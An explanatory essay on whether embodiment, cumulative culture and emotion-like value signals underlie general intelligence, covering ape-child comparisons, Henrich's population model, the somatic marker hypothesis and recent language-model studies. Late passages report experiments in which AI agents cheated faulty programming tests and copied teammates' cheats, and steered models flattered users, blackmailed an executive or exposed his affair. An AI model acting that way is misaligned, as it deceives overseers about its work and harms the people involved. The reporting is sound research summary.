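In *Virtually Impossible*, Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues use a stricter test for software. To count as an autonomous agent, it must sense its environment and act on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, in ways that affect what it senses later. A model that operates a computer by clicking and typing meets most of these conditions, because each click changes what it sees next. But it may not be pursuing its own agenda, since a user normally sets the task.

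It seems more useful to ask what a particular argument for embodiment requires. Computer use is enough for learning causes by intervention, at least causes inside the computer. It can't teach the tacit skill of carrying a full cup. A simulated body helps with that only if the simulated cup behaves like a real one. Kugele and colleagues cite a survey of 82 roboticists, many of whom saw a significant "reality gap" between simulators and the world. Simulators also concentrate on vision, whereas human skin alone has four kinds of receptor for pressure and stretching.

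Kugele and colleagues asked whether simulated people can stand in for real ones in research, which requires a closer match than training a robot does. Figure's whole-body controller went directly from simulation to real robots. Its developers had varied the simulated conditions widely so that the real world would be just one more variation. For walking and balance, then, a learner can get much of what it needs from a simulated body.

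All of these robot studies measured physical tasks. A body could help with general intelligence in a stronger sense only if practice with it also improved unrelated work, such as keeping accounts. A fair comparison of learners with and without a body would therefore have to include tasks that involve no movement. Held and Hein, who compared a kitten that walked with one that only watched, did not need to test unrelated abilities.

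## Learning from others and building on what they knew

A healthy, curious child would still not get far without learning from others. A nurse who takes up bookkeeping uses numerals, double entry and tax rules that other people developed over centuries, and she would be unlikely to invent any of them herself. Several anthropologists and psychologists conclude that human generality belongs largely to groups. They argue that people can take on almost any task mainly because someone else has already worked out how to do it and because people are unusually good at learning from one another.

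### How a group comes to know more than its members

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares human culture to a ratchet. Each generation copies a skill well enough to keep it from slipping back, and now and then somebody improves it. Over time this produces cumulative culture, a body of knowledge that no individual could have invented alone. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) gives the example of bone-tipped arrows from Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. Making one took fourteen steps, seven tools and four kinds of wood, and a small error could ruin the result.

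A learner who can't tell which steps matter does best to copy all of them. Children do this even when they can see that some steps are useless. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box, and included some actions that did nothing. When the box was transparent, which made the useless actions obvious, the chimpanzees mostly skipped them but the children still copied them. Skipping steps works better for a simple box, but copying them all would work better for learning to make an arrow, where it is harder to tell which steps matter.

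It also matters whom people copy. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who built mathematical models of culture in the 1980s, showed that a population can improve a technique that none of its members understands, as long as learners tend to copy whoever gets the best results.

People also teach. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* reports little evidence of explicit teaching in apes, whose adults mostly just tolerate young animals watching them. Apes do have traditions, though. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* recounts the primatologist Christophe Boesch's complaint that researchers apply a double standard, because nobody seems to require proof of imitation or teaching before calling a difference among humans cultural.

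The modest claim is that culture makes learning more efficient, because each learner doesn't have to rediscover everything. Moll and Tomasello (2007) go further and argue that children develop uniquely powerful ways of representing the world by regularly taking part in cooperative, cultural activities. On this view, children acquire some of their ability to think from culture, as well as things to think about.

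### The same tests for children and apes

If humans simply have more of every mental ability than apes, young children should do better than apes at everything. If humans are specialised for learning from others, children too young for school should be ahead mainly on social tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. Everyone took the same 16 tasks, which lasted three to five hours in all. These are the percentages of correct responses:

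| Type of task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical, overall** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social, overall** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Following gaze and understanding intentions | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees tied overall on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. Within the physical tasks, chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to get a reward that was out of reach (74% to 23%), while children were better at working out where a reward was from the noise it made (85% to 61%). Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans may therefore be distinctive in understanding hidden causes in general, not just other people's intentions.

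The social result also depends heavily on one task. The overall social score is the average of the three rows below it, so the 76-point gap in learning from a demonstration accounts for about two-thirds of the children's lead over the chimpanzees. That ability matters most to the cultural theory, but each participant had only three trials at the task.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that this and similar studies gave children an unfair advantage. They compare the studies to early intelligence tests of American army recruits, in which recent immigrants scored badly partly because they knew less English. The children lived with families and had seen people point at things every day, while the apes lived in institutions. The two groups also differed in age (the apes were 3 to 21 years old), recruitment and test procedures.

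Some of these differences probably mattered little. The children also sat behind a clear window, although some apes faced a mesh panel. The apes were bolder than the children with new people and objects, so shyness doesn't explain their low scores. Bad testing conditions should also have lowered the apes' scores on the physical tasks, where the chimpanzees did as well as the children.

Experience with human gestures is harder to dismiss, because it would help mainly with the social tasks. Leavens and colleagues point to an earlier study in which two apes raised among people used pointing to find hidden objects about as well as children did. *Emotional engagements predict and enhance social cognition in young chimpanzees* reports that two groups of nursery-raised chimpanzees differed significantly in cooperation and joint attention. If upbringing has such large effects, the scores are weaker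 evidence that only humans evolved these skills and better evidence that growing up in a culture changes what an individual can do, which is closer to what Moll and Tomasello claim.

### Why the size of a group might matter

Henrich's 2004 paper contains a simple mathematical model of how a group gains or loses a skill. Each member of a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners do better through luck or experiment. The average skill then changes in each generation by

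change in average skill = −*a* + *b* × (0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *N* is the number of people who learn from one another, and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss *a* is how far the most common result of copying falls short of the expert's skill, so it is large for things that are hard to learn. The spread *b* is how much the results vary between learners.

The formula combines two effects. With the kind of random variation Henrich assumes, the best of *N* people is on average *b* × ln *N* above the group's average. That person's pupils end up on average *a* − 0.577*b* below their teacher. The group improves if the first number is larger than the second.

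Suppose *a* is 8 and *b* is 1. In a group of 4,000 learners, the best person is 8.3 points above average and the pupils end up 7.4 points below that person, so the average rises by 0.9 points per generation. In a group of 800, the best person is only 6.7 points above average, so the average falls by 0.7 points. The group needs about 1,670 learners to keep the skill. An easier skill, with an *a* of 5, needs only about 83 learners, so shrinking from 4,000 to 800 only slows the group's improvement.

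Henrich used the model to explain the archaeology of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Bone tools had disappeared from the Tasmanian record more than 3,000 years earlier, although stone tools had improved somewhat. He estimated that about 800 Tasmanians would have been learning a given skill from one another, too few to keep the hardest skills.

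Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and this use of it. They argue that the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making is the bone point, which was easy to make. Tasmanians went on making harder things, such as woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes. The model also assumes that everyone copies the most skilled person, but studies of small societies suggest people learn mostly from their parents. If people learn only from their parents, or copy whatever is most common, the link between population size and skill disappears.

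Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the original paper had already covered learning from parents. If people copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the predicted change in average skill per generation is multiplied by *p*. With *p* at one half, the group of 800 still loses 0.35 to 0.4 points per generation, instead of 0.7. The link between group size and skill disappears only if nobody ever copies a more successful outsider, and there is good evidence that people do. This version assumes that learning from parents causes no loss on average, which seems generous for a difficult skill.

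The evidence from real societies is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight tests that compared population size with at least one other explanation, and only two supported the model. Support comes mainly from societies that produce their own food. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more varied and complex tools. Among hunter-gatherers, according to *Expanding the causal menu*, environmental risk is a better predictor than population density.

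Henrich and colleagues object that most of the negative studies counted the people in each group, but the model is about how many people share information. A small band that often meets its neighbours may belong to a large pool of learners. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to test until somebody measures contact between groups. They also cite laboratory experiments in which larger groups were better at keeping and improving an unfamiliar skill, so the mechanism can work even if it doesn't explain what happened in Tasmania.

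A company can copy a trained network exactly, which makes both *a* and *b* in the equation zero. The copies are as good as the original, but they don't improve on it unless they go on learning and come to differ from one another.

### Language models as a cultural technology

A language model starts with a large cultural inheritance because its training text contains much of what people have written down. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that people should therefore compare such models with writing, libraries and markets rather than with intelligent agents. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters shaped the reply.

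They compare this to a market price. The price of copper reflects mines, strikes and factory orders that no buyer knows about, and is useful even though it leaves out nearly all the detail. A language model similarly condenses a vast body of text and lets people rearrange it, for example by turning a legal argument into plain English.

Farrell and colleagues think that intelligent agents, unlike large models, act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise them in the light of evidence and choose new goals. People and other animals do this. Culture spreads what individuals discover, and without those discoveries there would be nothing worth copying. Farrell and colleagues expected large models to be least accurate in situations that were rare in the training data or entirely new, and thought that more data and computing would not turn the models into agents. *AI as Social Technology*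 (2026) repeats the central claim that it is a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

A 2023 experiment by Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik supported the distinction between passing on knowledge and discovering it. They gave people and language models problems such as choosing an object to draw a circle with when no compass is available. The options included a ruler, which usually goes with a compass, and a teapot with a round base, which is the one that works. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time, and adults about 95%. GPT-4 managed about 76%, and an older OpenAI model less than 10%. The models did better when asked only which objects belong together.

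This early evidence comes from models that are long out of date. Even then, the large difference between the two OpenAI models suggested that the weakness might not be permanent. The problems were also quite easy, so success on them would not have shown that a model could discover anything new to humanity.

### Discoveries that no text contained

Mathematics now provides a much harder test. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in December 2026 that a five-page paper, posted by Anthropic on 2 December, had settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem asked whether every operation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of the space within itself, as a rotation of ordinary space keeps its axis in place. An internal Anthropic model found an operation that doesn't, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of the argument.

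In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the cheapest sets of links that connect every point in a network. A telephone company might use one to join a hundred towns with as little cable as possible. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the network's size, a combination researchers had sought for decades. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the three wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas, while they verified, simplified and clarified them.

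Nobody had found either answer before, so neither was in the training text. The models must have combined or extended what they had learned in ways that no person had managed. That is innovation by any ordinary standard, and it counts strongly against the idea that language models can only pass on what people already know. Farrell and colleagues did not quite hold that view, since they thought large models might reveal connections across human knowledge that no individual could see. But a proof that settles a famous problem is hard to describe as a summary or rearrangement of other people's work, unless most human mathematics can be described that way too.

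Their other distinctions are more convincing. People had chosen both problems long before, so the discoveries are little evidence of whether a model can find a worthwhile question. People and proof checkers also helped establish that the answers were right. Answers are unusually easy to check in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof but can't check a new theory of inflation in the same way. On the other hand, the models that learned the rules of hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 had to act, form a theory and revise it when a move went wrong, which is much of what Farrell and colleagues expect of an agent.

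The discoveries do not show that a machine can do without culture. The Anthropic model drew on a century of work on infinite-dimensional spaces, just as a human mathematician would have. AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go without studying human games, but people supplied the rules and it learned nothing beyond those three games. No machine has reached broad competence without learning from human culture, so the acquisition claim still holds if it means that somebody has to build up the knowledge first, much as somebody with a body has to supply the grounding that a machine borrows.

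### Whether AI agents build a culture of their own

Machines could become less dependent on human culture if they learned from one another and improved on what they learned. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied this using small networks trained with reinforcement learning. In one task, an agent on a seven-by-seven grid could see only the nine cells in front of it and had to discover the order in which to visit several goals.

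Each agent made a series of attempts. It could watch the best agent of the previous generation on the first attempt, but its chance of seeing that agent then fell steadily to zero, so it had to do the last attempt alone. With five attempts, for example, the chances would be 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%. The best agent of the new generation then became the example for the next. Agents earned rewards only for doing the task, not for copying.

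Successive generations did better than a single agent with the same total experience on the grid task, at memorising a sequence of digits, and at finding a short route between cities. In another version, each generation trained its weights from scratch while watching the previous one. On the digit task, the second generation outperformed a single network that had trained for as long as five generations combined.

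Part of this advantage probably comes from starting afresh, because a network that trains for a long time can get stuck in behavior it learned early. Resetting part of a single network also improved its performance, but combining resets with generations worked best.

The agents had first learned to learn from others by training beside an expert that made deliberate errors. On the digits task, later generations performed worse when the expert was too accurate, apparently because the agents came to rely on copying and explored too little. When the expert made too many errors, the agents could not learn from others. This resembles Henrich's model, in which a group needs both reasonably faithful copying and some variation.

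Cook and colleagues' agents show that machines can accumulate skill over generations, but only within narrow limits. A program picked the best agent each time, whereas people have to judge for themselves whom to copy. Each line of agents also worked on a single puzzle, so there is no evidence that what they inherited would help with a different one.

Language-model agents can pass on strategies in words. In December 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had them play a game in which an agent could give money to a partner, who received twice the amount. The richest half of each generation survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and therefore richer, while groups of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little or no improvement. This is cultural change, but cumulative culture in the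 full sense would require a group to develop something no single agent could. Any one of these agents could probably have thought of a generous strategy by itself.

Bad habits can spread too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Their instructions were not to cheat, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. In most of the 17 experiments, the agents were copies of one small OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, 7% of them cheated, for example by writing a program that simply returned the answer the faulty test expected. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

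The agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. When the record also included an audit that reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The rate may have stayed this high because the record still contained a method that worked. Copying successful people helps a human group only if success is a good sign of skill, and here the faulty test rewarded the wrong thing.

In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a different problem, no agent followed the cheater Vaid had planted. Cheating also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and whenever it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test.

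Vaid also tested whether the habit carried over to new work. Among agents that went on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect was lost. Notes might preserve a useful technique better than a bad habit, but Vaid did not test that.

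## Emotion as a guide to decisions

A learner who has inherited plenty of knowledge still has to choose what to do with it. A nurse who starts keeping accounts could check the receipts in a dozen orders, and at some point she has to pick one and begin. Some neuroscientists think people make such choices partly through emotion, which makes certain options feel wrong before the person has thought them through. If so, a machine with nothing like emotion might know a great deal and still make bad decisions.

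### Elliot and the somatic marker hypothesis

The neurologist Antonio Damasio described the best-known case in his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*. A patient he called Elliot had a good job and a family when he developed a brain tumour in his thirties. Surgeons removed it along with damaged tissue from his frontal lobes. Afterwards Elliot still scored well on intelligence tests, and his memory and language were fine. But he could spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date or by size. He lost his job, put his savings into a venture that went bankrupt, and divorced twice.

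In the laboratory, Elliot could list several ways to handle an awkward social situation and predict where each would lead, but he then remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. He also told Damasio that subjects that had once stirred him no longer did, and Damasio suspected that this loss of feeling was connected to his trouble deciding.

His explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). Suppose an evasive landlord once kept a tenant's deposit. The loss upset her, and her stomach tightened. Her brain stored a link between that kind of landlord and that bodily state, using the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. Years later she views eight flats, and one landlord is evasive in the same way. Her stomach tightens before she has compared any rents, so she drops that flat and thinks about the other seven. Bechara, Damasio and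 colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, liken a negative marker to an alarm bell and a positive one to a beacon.

The marker only assists reasoning, so the tenant still has to compare seven flats. She may not notice the signal, and her body may not react either. Damasio also proposed an "as-if" loop, in which the brain recreates its record of the bodily state without changing the body. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, the brain uses this loop more often than not.

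### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's group at the University of Iowa designed a card game to measure the problem. A player gets $2,000 in play money and draws cards from any of four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a fine. The player doesn't know the payoffs, or that the game ends after 100 cards.

| | Decks A and B | Decks C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per card | $100 | $50 |
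| Fines per ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
| Net result per ten cards | −$250 | +$250 |

A card from deck A or B is therefore worth (10 × $100 − $1,250) ÷ 10 = −$25 on average, while a card from deck C or D is worth (10 × $50 − $250) ÷ 10 = +$25. Decks A and B lose money overall even though they pay more each time.

In 1997 the group measured how much ten healthy people and six patients with ventromedial damage sweated while playing the game. Bechara and colleagues report that the healthy players began to sweat more before drawing from a bad deck, and to prefer the good decks, while they still couldn't say which decks were bad. On average they had a hunch by about the 50th card and could explain the game by about the 80th. The patients sweated after wins and losses, as the healthy players did, but not in anticipation, and they played badly. Several of them worked out which decks were bad but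 kept choosing them, much as Elliot could describe a sensible plan without following it.

### What the players knew, and how the decks began

The researchers had interrupted the game to ask players what they knew and felt about it. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that such vague questions missed much of what players knew. They asked 20 students more precise questions after the 20th card and every ten cards after that, for example having them rate each deck and estimate its average result. Another 20 students got the original questions.

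At every stage, most of the students who got the precise questions could identify one of the two decks that had given them the best results so far. Those who chose well could nearly always justify the choice with figures. In a follow-up, Maia and McClelland (2005) reported that by the 50th card at least 80% of these students knew that the $50 decks were better. Conscious knowledge could therefore explain both the good choices and the sweating.

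Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis concerns emotional signals, whether or not the player is conscious of them. They also asked why the patients who knew which decks were bad didn't sweat, if sweating merely reflects knowledge. The students' answers can't settle this question because Maia and McClelland didn't measure sweating.

The order of the cards is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* prints the original sequence, in which the first eight cards of deck B each pay $100 with no fine. A player who starts there is $800 ahead after eight cards, compared with $400 from deck D. The ninth card of deck B carries a $1,250 fine. Players therefore first learn that a bad deck is good and then have to reverse that lesson, which people with ventromedial damage find hard in much simpler tasks.

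In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah changed the order of the cards so that the bad decks no longer had this early advantage. According to Maia and McClelland, patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. If the patients had lacked the markers needed for good decisions, they should have done badly in this version too.

Bechara and colleagues argue that reversing a habit itself requires an emotional "stop" signal. Maia and McClelland answer that the damaged region connects directly to the striatum, a deeper part of the brain that helps select actions, so the signal need not pass through the body. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a review from 2025, also rejects the idea that the signal must pass through the body. In 2001 North and O'Carroll gave the card game to people with spinal-cord injuries, whose brains receive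 much less feedback from the body, and found no impairment. Damasio could explain this result with the as-if loop, but then the decision would not depend on a bodily reaction, and a machine might have an equivalent loop without a body.

Maia and McClelland claim only that no evidence yet requires the hypothesis, not that they have refuted it. The patients' difficulties in daily life are real on either account. The accounts differ on whether the missing signal is an emotion felt through the body or an estimate of what each choice is worth.

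### Value functions

Reinforcement learning has a precise version of such an estimate. A value function assigns each situation, or state, a number for how much reward the learner can expect from there on. Later rewards usually count for less:

V(s) = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after that, and γ a discount between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 now.

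A learner could play to the end, add up the rewards and correct its estimates afterwards. Temporal-difference learning corrects them after every step, by comparing the old estimate with the reward just received plus the estimate for the new state s′:

error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

new V(s) = old V(s) + α × error

The learning rate α sets how far each error moves the estimate. Suppose a chess program gets a reward of 1 for winning and values its current position at 0.60. It then makes a bad move, loses a knight, and values the new position at 0.20. There is no reward yet, so with γ at 0.9 the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.42. If α is 0.1, the program lowers the value of the earlier position to 0.60 − 0.042 = 0.558, without waiting for the game to end.

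Animal brains seem to use a similar error signal. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that this equation could explain recordings of dopamine cells in monkeys. The cells fired more when juice arrived unexpectedly, didn't react to juice the monkey had learned to expect, and paused when expected juice didn't come.

Bechara and colleagues mention a statistical analysis by Julie Stout, which found that the patients' choices in the card game followed the most recent outcome more than the whole history. In the equation, this resembles a learning rate close to 1, at which a single $100 card erases nearly all the effect of an earlier $1,250 fine.

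### Sutskever's argument

In the November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about a man who had lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and did fine on tests, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions built in by evolution shape people's value function, and that this may be part of what makes people effective.

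He contrasted this with the usual way of training language models to reason. A model may take thousands of steps before anyone scores its answer, and the training applies that one score to every step. With a value function, a model that recognised a dead end after a thousand steps could learn at once to avoid the choice that led there. A teenager learning to drive, who is ready after about ten hours, does something similar in his view, because she can tell how badly she is doing without an examiner.

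Sutskever thinks models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he doesn't think inherited knowledge fully explains the difference. Evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. People still learn them from far fewer examples than a model needs. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and people to one who does well after 100 hours and goes on to have the better career.

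A year later, the comparison needs some qualification, because the best models of late 2026 can learn an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game in about as many moves as a person, and people are themselves poor at far transfer. But Sutskever is still right about how much experience models need, since these were first trained on far more material than anyone could read in a lifetime.

### Whether the patients support the analogy

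Sutskever was speaking from memory and didn't name the man, but the story sounds like Elliot's. The card game supports the analogy better than the story does in one respect. The patients with ventromedial damage still reacted to wins and losses, so their response to reward worked, but they lacked a reaction before the choice, which is when a value function is useful.

But the damaged region contributes to reversal learning as well as to emotion, so the patients' injuries don't show that this function has to be emotional. A machine that estimated values without emotion might avoid Elliot's problem.

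Emotion can also make decisions worse. In 2005 Baba Shiv and colleagues, including Damasio, gave people 20 chances to keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that paid $2.50 or nothing. A bet returned $1.25 on average, so betting every time was the best policy. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet in about 84% of rounds and healthy people in about 58%, and the patients finished with more money. Healthy people became more cautious after a loss, although the odds hadn't changed.

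Elliot had also learned most of what he knew before his injury, so we can learn little from his case about whether a mind needs emotion to develop. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were sixteen months old. Both had normal basic cognitive abilities, but they ignored the future consequences of their actions and, unlike patients injured as adults, reasoned poorly about social and moral questions. These two cases suggest, though only weakly, that people can acquire much of their general ability without this system, but perhaps not an understanding of how to live with others.

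### What learned value models already do

Game-playing programs have used learned value functions for decades. AlphaZero had an excellent one, which let it judge a position without playing it out, but it was still narrow. A good value function is therefore not enough for generality.

Developers have also used value functions to train language models. In a common method, a second network estimates the score that an unfinished reply will get, and the training rewards the model for doing better than that estimate. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, left this network out when it trained its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. Its method has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the average. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, before rescaling. This is wasteful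 because every step of a right answer gets the same credit, including the useless ones, but R1 still became a strong reasoner.

Patel pointed out that DeepSeek had found it hard to learn the value of a half-finished solution, because a model may have a wrong idea and later recover from it. Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning, and that he expected value functions to become useful.

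Language models may already contain something like an emotional guide to decisions. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small network to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model would answer a question correctly. The network needed less than 1% of the numbers that make up that activity at a given layer, which they call "value neurons". They also found "dopamine neurons", whose activity rose when the model made unexpected progress and fell when its reasoning went wrong.

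They then set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to zero and tested it again. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 75.2 | 37.0 |
| School arithmetic | 93.0 | 52.8 |
| School science | 82.2 | 66.2 |
| Recall of facts (PopQA) | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| Recall of facts (EntityQuestions) | 27.2 | 24.2 |

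Setting the same number of random neurons to zero made almost no difference in maths. Without its value neurons, the model seems to have kept its knowledge but lost some of its ability to reason, which is loosely like Elliot's condition. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, partly because many of the value neurons may just be unusually active. In another layer, a standard method for finding important neurons, unrelated to reward, also identified 1% of neurons whose removal did serious damage, though less than removing the value neurons did.

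### Speed or transfer

Sutskever conceded that anything a learner can do with a value function it can also do without one, "just more slowly", so his proposal is a claim about efficiency. But speed matters for generality because people seldom get thousands of attempts at a task. For example, a nurse learning to keep accounts would lose the job if she had to ruin a hundred sets before she improved.

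It is less clear that a value function would help a model apply its learning to new tasks. An estimate of who is winning at chess does not help with bookkeeping. To help with bookkeeping, the value function would have to estimate progress in a kind of work the model had never done, which already requires generalisation. The proposal could therefore assume the ability it was supposed to explain.

Sutskever's partial answer is that emotions are useful in many situations because they are simple. Fear of falling works on a ladder or a ship without any new learning. But simple signals have limits, and he mentions that hunger is a poor guide where food is abundant. Fear might make the nurse check her accounts twice, but it won't help her find the wrong entry.

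Xu and colleagues found that the most important value neurons for competition maths, school arithmetic and school science overlapped far more than chance would predict. This suggests that the model may have a common signal for whether its work is going well. However, all three tests use short questions with definite answers, so they are fairly similar.

An experiment could test whether a value function only speeds up training or also improves transfer. Researchers would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a value function and one without, and stop each when it reached the same score. They would then give both copies an unrelated task. If the copy trained with the value function did better, it had learned something more widely useful. Equal performance would mean the value function had only saved time.

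### Attention, curiosity and commitment

Emotions may help in ways that have little to do with estimating value. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories* notes that somatic markers also signal that a decision needs attention. For example, when smoke appears, a sudden fright makes someone stop writing an email and look at it. Software can do this with an alarm that interrupts other work, if someone has worked out what should trigger it.

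Curiosity helps when rewards are rare. Programmers can imitate it by rewarding an agent for reaching situations that it predicts badly, which encourages it to explore. A well-known weakness of this method is that an agent that finds a television showing random noise may watch it forever, because it never learns to predict the next picture.

The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that emotions also make promises and threats believable. Someone known for her temper may spend $100 to punish a $50 theft. This is foolish once the theft has happened, but her reputation discourages thieves. A machine might make its promises and threats believable with a rule that others can inspect.

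*Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to build such functions into machines and reports a claim that they improve transfer. Its main numerical example is a memory system that stores emotional information with each item. The system scored 89.3% on one dataset, compared with 80.0% for a version without emotion. However, the task was to classify people's emotional expressions, so the result is little evidence that emotion helps with other kinds of work. The survey also mentions a robot that people liked more when it apologised for its mistakes, although the job took longer.

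### Emotion-like representations in language models

Nobody designed language models to have emotions, but a network can more easily predict what an angry customer will write if it represents the customer's anger. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such representations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result is an emotion vector, a pattern of activity typical of an emotion such as desperation.

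The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user reported taking a painkiller and feeling great, activity along the "terrified" vector was higher for a dose of 8,000 milligrams than for one of 1,000.

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that finding a pattern doesn't prove that it affects what a model does. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding or subtracting a vector from the model's internal activations as it runs. They first had the model choose between pairs of activities. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity, and adding the "hostile" vector made it less likely.

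They also gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when they strongly subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they strongly added it. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect. In one example, a model steered towards desperation cheated without any sign of emotion in what it wrote.

Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to flatter users and agree with false beliefs, while subtracting them made it harsh. In a test where the model could blackmail an executive over an affair, a little anger made blackmail more common, but a lot of anger made it less common. This was partly because the very angry model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten him with.

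*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found similar representations in nine small open models, and steering them changed behaviour even in a model with only 124 million weights. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that emotional directions were consistent across datasets and languages.

An experiment from November 2026 comes closer to Damasio's idea. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models write short passages about two imaginary zones with meaningless names such as K7 and M2. They then had each model process the same text again, adding a "good" or "bad" vector only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they stopped adding the vector and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in.

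The words were identical every time, so only the model's stored internal activity could make a difference. Five of the seven models became more likely to choose a zone paired with the good vector and less likely to choose one paired with the bad vector. Stronger steering had a larger effect, and random vectors had a much smaller one. This is rather like a somatic marker, since a stored signal changes a later choice without appearing in the text. The effect was about as large when the passages described a visit by a woman called Maya, so the signal was attached to the place more than to the model.

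The researchers supplied the signal in this case, whereas a person's brain has to form a marker from how things turned out. Berg and Kaiser describe work that helps fill this gap, in which Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov compared a model's activity on rewarded and punished attempts at an emotionally neutral task. The difference between the two did some of what a value function should do. It lined up with positive and negative emotions, tracked whether the model was achieving its goal, and affected how often the model backtracked.

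When Patel asked whether pretraining might supply a value function, Sutskever said it could but that this wasn't obvious. Berg and Kaiser found relevant evidence in OLMo-2-32B, an open model with published intermediate versions. After pretraining on text prediction, the good–bad direction was already present but had almost no effect on the model's choices. The effect appeared mainly when developers trained the model to favour replies that people or other models had preferred.

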